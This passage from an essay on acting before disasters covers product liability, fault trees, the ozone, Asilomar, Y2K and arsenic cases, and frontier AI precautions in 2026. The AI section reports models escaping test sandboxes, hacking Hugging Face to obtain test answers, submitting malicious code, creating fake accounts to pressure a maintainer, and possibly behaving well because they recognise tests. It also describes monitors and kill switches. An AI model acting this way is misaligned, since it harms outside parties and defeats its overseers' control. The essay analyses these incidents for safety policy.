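But the threat can also discourage useful products. Viscusi and Michael Moore found that research spending rises with liability costs up to a point, then falls when those costs are very high. Viscusi also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who compared US states between 1981 and 2000 and estimated that laws restricting lawsuits prevented 24,000 accidental deaths. This is weaker evidence about products than it sounds, because some of the laws limited damages in general, including awards against doctors, and states that passed them may have differed in other ways.

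Many injured people never file a claim. Among patients injured by negligent care in Californian hospitals in 1974, no more than one in ten filed a claim, and only 40% of claims led to a payment. If the same rates held for products, firms would pay for at most 4% of the injuries they caused. Large awards can make up some of the difference, but they are hard to predict, so firms struggle to work out which precautions are worth the money.

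Rose-Ackerman argues that lawsuits suit very unlikely harms, because writing and enforcing a rule for each one would cost too much. This holds only if the firm can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 million sells a product with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $500,000, and it would not spend $1 million to remove the danger. Rose-Ackerman therefore prefers regulation when firms are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, or when nobody can trace the harm to one source.

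### Finding a harm that has never occurred

| Method | Who pays | Did an incident create it? | Can it find a harm that has never occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification | Insurers at first, now manufacturers | No single disaster, though insurers feared another great fire | Yes, if a new product fails in a familiar way |
| Crash-test ratings | Insurers and taxpayers | No, crash data were enough | No, they generalise from past crashes |
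| Failure analysis | Manufacturers | No | Yes, if somebody thinks of it |
| Near-miss reports | Taxpayers | A crash determined the timing | Yes, if somebody notices a smaller error first |
| Product liability | Firms, insurers and customers | It grew out of individual injuries | Not directly, but it gives firms a reason to look |

Laboratories can catch a dangerous product that has never hurt anyone, as long as they know what kind of danger to look for. *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats* (Greshko, 2025), a sponsored article for UL, retells the story of an inventor who in 1903 challenged UL to find a fault in his homemade gas generator. A moderate test blew it to pieces. UL's engineers had never seen that generator, but they knew that the gas could explode, whereas they did not know that asbestos could damage the lungs.

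Failure analysis comes closest to real foresight because, unlike hospital injury counts, it starts from the design rather than from an injury. It can also get around part of the problem with rare events. By the rule of three, showing directly that a fallen heater keeps running no more than once in 500,000 falls would take 1.5 million falls without a failure. An engineer with a fault tree can instead test the parts separately, using 3,000 trials to show that the switch fails no more than once in 1,000 and 1,500 to show that the cut-out fails no more than once in 500. The firm can run all 4,500 trials before it sells any heaters.

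The saving depends on the tree being right. If the engineer overlooks the shared relay and tests each device on a separate bench, all 4,500 trials could go perfectly even though the true risk is about 50 times the estimate.

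## Precautions taken on theory alone

An engineer can use a fault tree to find a danger in a heater before anyone buys one. Governments and scientists have also sometimes anticipated dangers to millions of people. The US banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they feared creating a new disease. In the late 1990s companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking computers for the year 2000 bug while most of them still worked.

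Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the US. They had expected to find that regulators had done their job badly. They concluded that luck had helped and that some of the harm might still come. But they also concluded that regulators had often followed a sensible strategy of starting with strict precautions, testing how large the danger was, learning from small errors, and then relaxing or tightening the rules. This strategy keeps the trial and error that Wildavsky preferred to prevention, but adds protection against the worst outcomes.

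### Spray cans and the ozone layer

CFCs are not poisonous, do not burn and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers had used them in refrigerators since the 1930s and in spray cans since the Second World War, and by 1974 spray cans accounted for about half of the world's consumption. That June the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that this stability was itself the problem:

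1. CFCs survive long enough for winds to carry them into the stratosphere, which can take ten years.
2. Ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine.
3. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen, which absorbs less ultraviolet light.
4. The chlorine can then react again, so a little of it can destroy tens of thousands of times as much ozone.
5. More ultraviolet light reaches the ground. Molina and Rowland expected each 1% loss of ozone to increase skin cancer by 2%.

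Researchers tested the theory that CFCs destroy ozone one step at a time, because nobody could check it just by measuring ozone. Ozone levels can vary by 25% from day to day, and most scientists doubted that they could detect a loss caused by CFCs until it reached about 5%. By late 1975, researchers using weather balloons had found that CFCs were reaching the stratosphere in the predicted amounts and thinning out above about nine miles, where ultraviolet light should break them up. In laboratories, light from ultraviolet lamps split the molecules and released chlorine.

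Industry conceded the early steps of the theory that CFCs deplete ozone within about a year, but argued that nobody had shown the loss would be large enough to matter. The American Chemical Society complained that any restriction would be the first regulation based entirely on an unverified prediction.

Before the government acted, consumers switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, and S.C. Johnson, a large maker of household sprays, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Hydrocarbon gases could replace CFCs in most cans. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict CFC sprays if the agency could reasonably anticipate danger to health or welfare, a much lower standard than proof. The EPA banned most CFC sprays in 1978, with exceptions for uses such as some medicines.

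CFCs from a refrigerator do the same damage as those from a spray can, but the EPA backed away from banning them in refrigerators, partly because manufacturers said they had no affordable substitute. In 1980 it proposed limiting total CFC production instead. It received about 2,000 complaints, many of them from a coalition of some 500 companies, and never issued the rule. Like the United States, Canada and a few Scandinavian countries banned CFC sprays, but most of Europe did not.

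Growth in the remaining uses can quickly cancel the effect of a partial ban. If a ban removed a quarter of the world's CFC use and the rest grew by 7% a year, a rate American scientists projected in 1979, world use would return to its old level in just over four years. By the mid-1980s, according to Morone and Woodhouse, the world was releasing as much ozone-depleting material as it had at the height of the controversy.

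### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Meanwhile the forecasts became more reassuring. In 1979 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated that the world would eventually lose about 16.5% of its ozone if CFC use stayed constant. Later committees put the loss at between 6% and 12% in 1982, and between 2% and 4% in 1983. Under a strategy of testing, learning and relaxing, the lower estimates would have been a reason to loosen precautions.

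In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Scientists had expected the loss to be spread evenly around the planet, according to OpenMind. The following year Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, proposed that clouds in the very cold polar stratosphere help release chlorine, which then destroys ozone when the sun returns. Earlier models had left out these reactions. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical, but after a decade of research scientists had not predicted where or how fast the damage would appear.

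In September 1987 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze CFC use and then halve it by the end of the century. The ozone hole influenced this agreement less than the dates suggest. In March 1985, before the British team reported the hole, a conference of 43 nations had produced a treaty on ozone research and agreed to meet in 1987 to consider controls. New calculations had also raised the forecast ozone loss to about 15% if CFC use kept growing. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), Rowland attributed both agreements to concerns about skin cancer, damage to other species and the climate.

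The negotiators also had no proof that CFCs had caused the hole. The research flights that provided the strongest evidence were still under way over Antarctica when countries signed the protocol. But everyone at the talks knew about the hole. That knowledge probably made several governments more willing to accept large cuts, though they had refused even to ban spray cans a few years earlier.

The ozone hole had a clearer effect on later decisions. In March 1988, after a scientific review linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said it would stop making them. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the planned halving of production with an almost complete end to it in rich countries by 1996. Theory was enough to bring about a ban on the use that was easiest to give up and a plan for talks, but the full phase-out came only after the damage was visible.

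### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium infected a laboratory worker and then spread. Berg cancelled the experiment. In July 1974 a committee he led published a letter asking scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and they did.

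The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed to continue the pause on the riskiest experiments and to allow the rest under precautions that matched the possible danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued detailed guidelines:

- They banned six types of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms outdoors.
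- They required physical containment. For the most hazardous permitted work, this meant airlocks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air.
- They required biological containment. Scientists could use only approved bacteria, and for riskier work these had to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

Researchers then tested how dangerous the work was. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the usual laboratory strain, E. coli K-12, and all the bacteria died within days. Over two years, researchers regularly tested the stools of 64 people who worked with the strain and never found it. In another experiment, scientists tried to create a dangerous organism on purpose by putting a virus's DNA into E. coli and giving the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations made mice ill, and did so much less often than the virus alone would have. Critics pointed out that this one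 combination had created a new route of infection.

Most biologists found the results reassuring. The NIH loosened the guidelines four times between 1978 and 1982, and by then it no longer banned any type of experiment. Members of Congress had proposed 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but neither chamber voted on any of them. Morone and Woodhouse consider this the most complete example of their strategy.

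Some biologists thought from the start that the danger was exaggerated. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but argued at Asilomar for ending the pause. The tests largely support this view of the risk, so Asilomar may not have prevented any harm. But they don't show that the pause was a mistake, because nobody had the results in 1974 and waiting a few months had little downside.

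Others object that the agenda was too narrow because the organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Marken, in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, argues that the Asilomar approach equated physical containment with safety. This is little help with organisms meant for release, such as genetically modified crops. In 1984 a judge delayed an outdoor test of a microbe designed to protect plants from frost, partly because the questions it raised were still unsettled.

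Scientists may also have had selfish reasons to play down the danger once Congress threatened to regulate them, and the NIH was both funding the research and writing the rules. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part, but note that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest, and nuclear experts kept disagreeing in public.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), examines whether the popular account of Asilomar, in which scientists foresaw a danger and acted, is true. Katja Grace interviewed two of the organisers, Berg and David Baltimore. The paper considers how new the fears were. They were not entirely new, since laboratory workers had often caught diseases from the organisms they studied, and one study covered almost 4,000 such infections. The biologists at Asilomar were imagining a familiar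 kind of accident with an unfamiliar organism, which takes less foresight than predicting a completely new kind of harm.

### The year 2000 fault

In the 1960s computer storage was so expensive that programmers wrote years with two digits. A program that stored 2000 as "00" might read it as 1900 and then miscalculate somebody's age or reject a valid credit card. Most programmers assumed that someone would replace their programs long before this mattered.

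The Y2K fault caused trouble well before 2000. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) describes a British shop that reportedly rejected tinned meat in the late 1980s because its computer calculated that the tins were nearly 90 years old. The later work to fix the fault was therefore partly a response to small incidents, and partly to the fear that thousands of more serious failures would happen at once.

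A company could test for the year 2000 problem by setting its clocks forward. When Chrysler did so at a car factory in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 of the small computers that control its machinery. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a problem.

Those results suggest that whether testing was worth the money depended on how much damage the faults could do. If each test cost $1,000, a firm would pay $832,000 to find three faults. If each fault would only have stopped a production line, at a cost of $100,000, it would have been cheaper to wait and repair them afterwards. But if one of them could have wrecked a $10 million plant, the tests would have cost far less than the damage they could prevent.

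Auditors gave managers another reason to act. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they would need evidence that essential systems would work in 2000 before approving their accounts. Martyn Thomas, who ran consulting services on the year 2000 problem for Deloitte & Touche, recalls that some suppliers took advantage of this by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would replace it.

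The US spent an estimated $100 billion preparing for the Y2K bug, and one estimate of worldwide spending was $500 billion. Hundreds of computers failed after midnight on 31 December 1999, but people fixed most of them quickly. A few failures were more serious. An article in Gulf Times describes a medical screening program that, starting in January 2000, wrongly told women at high risk that they needed no further tests.

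### Whether the spending was necessary

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had said much the same in newspaper articles before 2000. The main evidence is that countries which did little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and a British group advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year, but nothing serious happened there. Many small businesses also did nothing beforehand and repaired whatever broke.

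The late starters' success puzzled people who had managed the repairs. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* quotes a banking representative who said the question was "plaguing all of us". Defenders of the spending have offered several answers:

- The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong.
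- The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) says that late starters learned from others' work, did more in the last two months than outsiders realised, and had help from multinational companies. Many of them also temporarily set their clocks back.
- Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that embarrassed organisations abroad had hidden their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

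Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, and that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. Quiggin also asks why Australia didn't learn from others too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. This is a fair criticism of Australia, but it doesn't show that everyone could have waited, because somebody had to correct the software first. Italian offices used software that American companies had already corrected.

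Quiggin also thinks that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. A consulting firm had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, yet nobody reported a failure in a critical system. Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, which is too confident. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three, which would imply five or six in 2000. That would still have been far fewer than many people feared.

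The Senate committee judged the spending justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, when experts expected 2% to 3% of the computer chips built into other equipment to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%, but by then most of the money had been spent. Repairing essential systems seems to have been worthwhile, but many organisations probably should have waited for better evidence before replacing everything else.

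Managers had little reason to wait. A manager who left a system alone would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit if it failed, but get little credit if it worked. A manager who spent too much could say the spending had prevented a disaster. Quiggin suggests this helps explain why the panic was worst in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on lawsuits.

### What made action possible

| | CFC sprays | Genetic engineering | Year 2000 fault |
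|---|---|---|---|
| How certain was the mechanism? | Tests soon confirmed the main steps, but not the size of the loss | Very uncertain, until laboratory tests | Certain, though few knew which systems had the fault |
| What did precautions cost? | Little for sprays, much more for refrigerators | Delayed research and special laboratories | About $100 billion in the US |
| Were there substitutes? | Yes, for most sprays | Weakened bacteria, or a different experiment | Corrected or new software |
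| Who had to act? | A limited number of firms, but in many countries | A small profession, with the NIH as a major funder | Millions of organisations |
| Was there a deadline? | No | No | Yes |

Low cost and a small number of actors clearly helped with spray cans and genetic engineering, but the year 2000 work went ahead without either. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, found it surprising that companies and governments that usually opposed precautions against environmental dangers championed this one. One reason may be that a bank that failed to fix its computers would have lost its own records, whereas a country that kept using CFCs would have shared the damage with the whole world. The deadline also meant nobody could postpone the work indefinitely.

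In all three cases, people could also test the danger without causing the disaster. Morone and Woodhouse think this explains why arguments about genetic engineering died down while those about nuclear power did not. Biologists could feed bacteria to volunteers, but engineers could not melt down enough full-sized reactors to learn how often or how badly they would fail. A 1975 study put the chance of the worst plausible reactor accident at one in a billion per year, and experts were still arguing about its estimates a decade later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly finds that societies manage risks better when they understand how the harm would come about, even if the technology is new.

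### A warning that farmers ignored

Three famous successes chosen in hindsight can't show how often foresight fails, just as a list of safety laws can't show how often disasters lead to new laws. The five cases in *Averting Catastrophe* are a slightly better sample because they include global warming, which no country had then done more than research. But Morone and Woodhouse also started from the fact that the US had avoided catastrophe, so they were likely to find strategies that seemed to work.

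Early warnings about arsenic sprays were sound but had little effect. American farmers began using arsenic against insects in the 1860s and 1870s. In 1887 somebody suggested that residues on food might cause chronic illness, and in 1891 the magazine *Garden and Forest* warned of the danger of spreading hundreds of tons of poison across the continent. A few early tests gave reason to worry about the soil, but more reassuring tests got wider publicity. By the 1920s some orchards had 600 parts per million of arsenic in their soil, more than 40 times the natural level, and young trees struggled to grow there.

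Almost none of the conditions that helped in the other cases applied. Hundreds of thousands of farmers would have had to change their practices, with no deadline and no equally effective substitute. They could see the bigger harvest within a season, while the arsenic took decades to build up. Serious regulation began only after 1919, when Boston's health department started seizing fruit, some of it with more than 20 times the residue accepted in international trade. In 1925 a British family fell ill after eating American apples, and Britain threatened to ban all American produce. Exporters then reduced the arsenic on exported fruit, but residues on fruit sold in the US stayed higher because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress.

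## Precautions in advanced AI before and after incidents

Governments and companies began planning for catastrophes from AI before any had happened. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if they lacked the right safeguards. Many companies have written similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the features these policies share.

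In 2026 developers had to decide whether to act on such plans, sometimes after a worrying test result and sometimes after a model had broken into another company's computers.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations got access through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

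Anthropic had not released the model, so no attack by outsiders using it can have prompted the decision. But Anthropic was guarding against a much worse version of the AI-aided hacking that had already begun. *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed such hacking in largely hypothetical terms in 2025, but by 2026 was describing real cases, including partly automated attacks by states.

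Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, since a company can attract customers by calling its product dangerously powerful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a step up from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation, considered two skills separately:

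- Exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.
- Finding flaws in the first place. Here the improvement was unclear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for looking.

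The May figure is about 3.6 times the baseline. If spending on the search rose by the same factor, the new model found no more flaws per dollar than older ones would have. It found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software.

The strictest form of the precaution lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented. But one company could impose the delay on its own and easily reverse it, which probably made it easier to act on a test result alone.

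### Three state laws

California's legislature passed a bill on frontier AI in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act. After a group of experts reported to him, he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, though no AI model had done anything on that scale when he signed it.

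New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its most serious incident on 21 July, but the Illinois legislature normally finishes its spring session in May, so it had probably already voted.

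No particular incident seems to explain any of these laws, which counts against the view that legislatures act only after a publicised harm. California's law on companion chatbots, by contrast, followed a teenager's death and a lawsuit.

However, the frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and follow the kind of plans that several already had. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explains how its existing practices fit California's law and says some go beyond current legal requirements. Mashaw and Harfst found much the same with recent car-safety rules. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have required more. For example, before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down promptly. That requirement looks more important after what happened at OpenAI in 2026.

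### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the test. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called this the first real case of developers losing control of an AI system, which had long been feared. The immediate damage was limited.

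People at OpenAI had seen some of the danger beforehand. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring, and the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time.

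The table lists the main precautions OpenAI has announced since then. Astra is a later model that OpenAI was still developing.

| When (2026) | Precaution | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The July incident |
| From 7 August | Monitored all use of Astra with tools | Evidence that Astra might be extremely good at hacking |
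| By 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks and held back the largest planned run | Both of the above |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of the most capable models | A second escape |
| October | Cut frontier training off from the internet | A series of incidents |
| November | Described a central system for stopping research models | Probably the slow response in September |

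The August measures are hard to attribute to one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards during development for any model that reached its top risk level, "Critical", so OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls for Astra even without the incident at Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

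The wider monitoring is easier to attribute to the incident. OpenAI already monitored its models for bad behaviour, but mainly in the work it thought riskiest. After July it required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The cost helps explain why it had not done so earlier. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, so a company that spends $50 million on that computing would pay about $10 million more. This fits the trigger view, since the remedy already existed and an incident made the company willing to pay for it.

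On 20 September an AI agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. These timings come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's new rules. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch failed.

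OpenAI did not restart that training run. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, OpenAI's reward system had already penalised escapes of this kind, so the company planned a new run with further training against such behaviour. This suggests that stronger containment was only part of the remedy.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several protections. Frontier training now runs without internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for ways out. Its central control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is a large improvement, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to stop the model.

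The layers also need to fail independently. In July the models used one shared internal service both to message each other and to reach the internet, a weakness similar to the heater's shared relay. OpenAI says it has reconfigured its systems to remove shared services that might be vulnerable.

### A government test that reached real people

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system. The team then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge. In ten of them, an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

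Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The code never entered the project, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

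AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it accepted that its design choices had partly made the behaviour possible. It no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. AISI (2026) also describes extensive work on isolation and monitoring.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation to examine whether the incident could be dismissed because the model thought the people were imaginary. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even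 when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that concludes on bad grounds that its targets aren't real could also do so outside a test.

Newer Claude models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised tests more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). If models behave well mainly when they suspect a test, good test results will be weaker evidence of how they act elsewhere.

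Developers also decide which models AISI sees before release, whereas a drug company must submit a new medicine to a regulator before selling it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

### A resignation and a call for an agreement

Warnings can attract attention even when nobody has been hurt. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

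The resignation's effect is hard to judge because OpenAI's second escape and the *New York Times* report on the ignored warnings came in the same month. OpenAI gave the escape as its reason for the September pause. Coxon may have made it easier for politicians to talk about extinction in public, but no precaution by either company clearly traces back to the resignation.

On 30 November the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. It said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI law, according to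 Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Also on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

The danger Burnham described is still in the future, but the year's incidents had made it much easier to imagine. The result so far resembles the ozone treaty of March 1985, which was signed before countries agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

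### Will there be a warning in time?

If AI could cause an irreversible disaster, much depends on whether smaller failures come first and whether people act on them. The hopeful view is that abilities grow gradually, so a model will do something alarming before any model can do something irreversible. Engineers then learn what to fix, and politicians who ignored theoretical arguments have a real example to consider. OpenAI's recent *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* presents a version of this view, arguing that governments should establish safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. It uses the company's own incidents as evidence that the whole industry needs higher standards.

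The best-known opposing argument comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. Yudkowsky described an experiment in which smoke filled a waiting room. Three-quarters of students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AGI, so he thought people would keep waiting for each other to react. The essay is about signs that AGI is near, but other writers have applied similar reasoning to accidents.

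A more recent essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that a disaster serves as a warning only if people understand beforehand what it would mean. It concludes that campaigners should make their case with the evidence they already have, as if no warning will ever come. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows. One reply accepts much of the essay but recommends preparing for any moment when policymakers are paying unusual attention, whether or not a disaster causes it.

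*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* also offers some evidence on how far a warning would change people's minds. It cites a study that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so a sceptic who moved that far could consistently support expensive precautions, although the essay treats 1% as disappointingly low.

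The events of 2026 give each side some support. Companies received warnings and acted on them. OpenAI, which called the July incident a "warning shot", halted valuable work after incidents in which nobody was injured. Anthropic searched its own records and, on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, disclosed three break-ins by its models. Engineers and managers can evidently learn from a near miss if it is embarrassing enough.

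The pessimists were right that the warnings would be ambiguous. In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the event primarily as a security problem and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The difference matters because a security problem calls for stronger barriers, while misalignment also calls for changes in training. Observers also disputed whether the July models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), said that if they had not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

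Some people also explained the event away, or at least drew a different lesson from it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Even people who take the incident seriously can reasonably share this worry, since a government could respond with rules about hacking and do nothing about models that pursue goals nobody gave them.

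An incident can also go unnoticed, in which case it can't warn anyone. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that had gone undetected since January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, an error had connected a test to the open internet, although the model's instructions said it had no access.

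*What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the Hugging Face hack was new, and raises the question of why it had such an effect. One plausible reason is that it had an identifiable victim outside the company, unlike most earlier misbehaviour in laboratories. If so, how much attention an incident gets depends partly on luck.

Nobody can yet test the claim that warnings will come too late. OpenAI tightened its controls after July and had another escape within three months. The second escape exposed another gap but did little harm, because the agent only sent questions to a chatbot. Finding gaps one escape at a time becomes far more dangerous as models become able to do more damage before anyone stops them.

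### Outside assessors, safety cases and incident reports

Developers have borrowed several methods from other industries. In November OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and a process for settling disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The assessors resemble the engineers at Underwriters Laboratories, but no insurer or building inspector refuses to deal with a developer that fails an assessment.

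The January break-in is the best evidence so far that outside assessors help. METR did not find it directly, but preparing records for an outsider exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. One case doesn't show how often this will happen.

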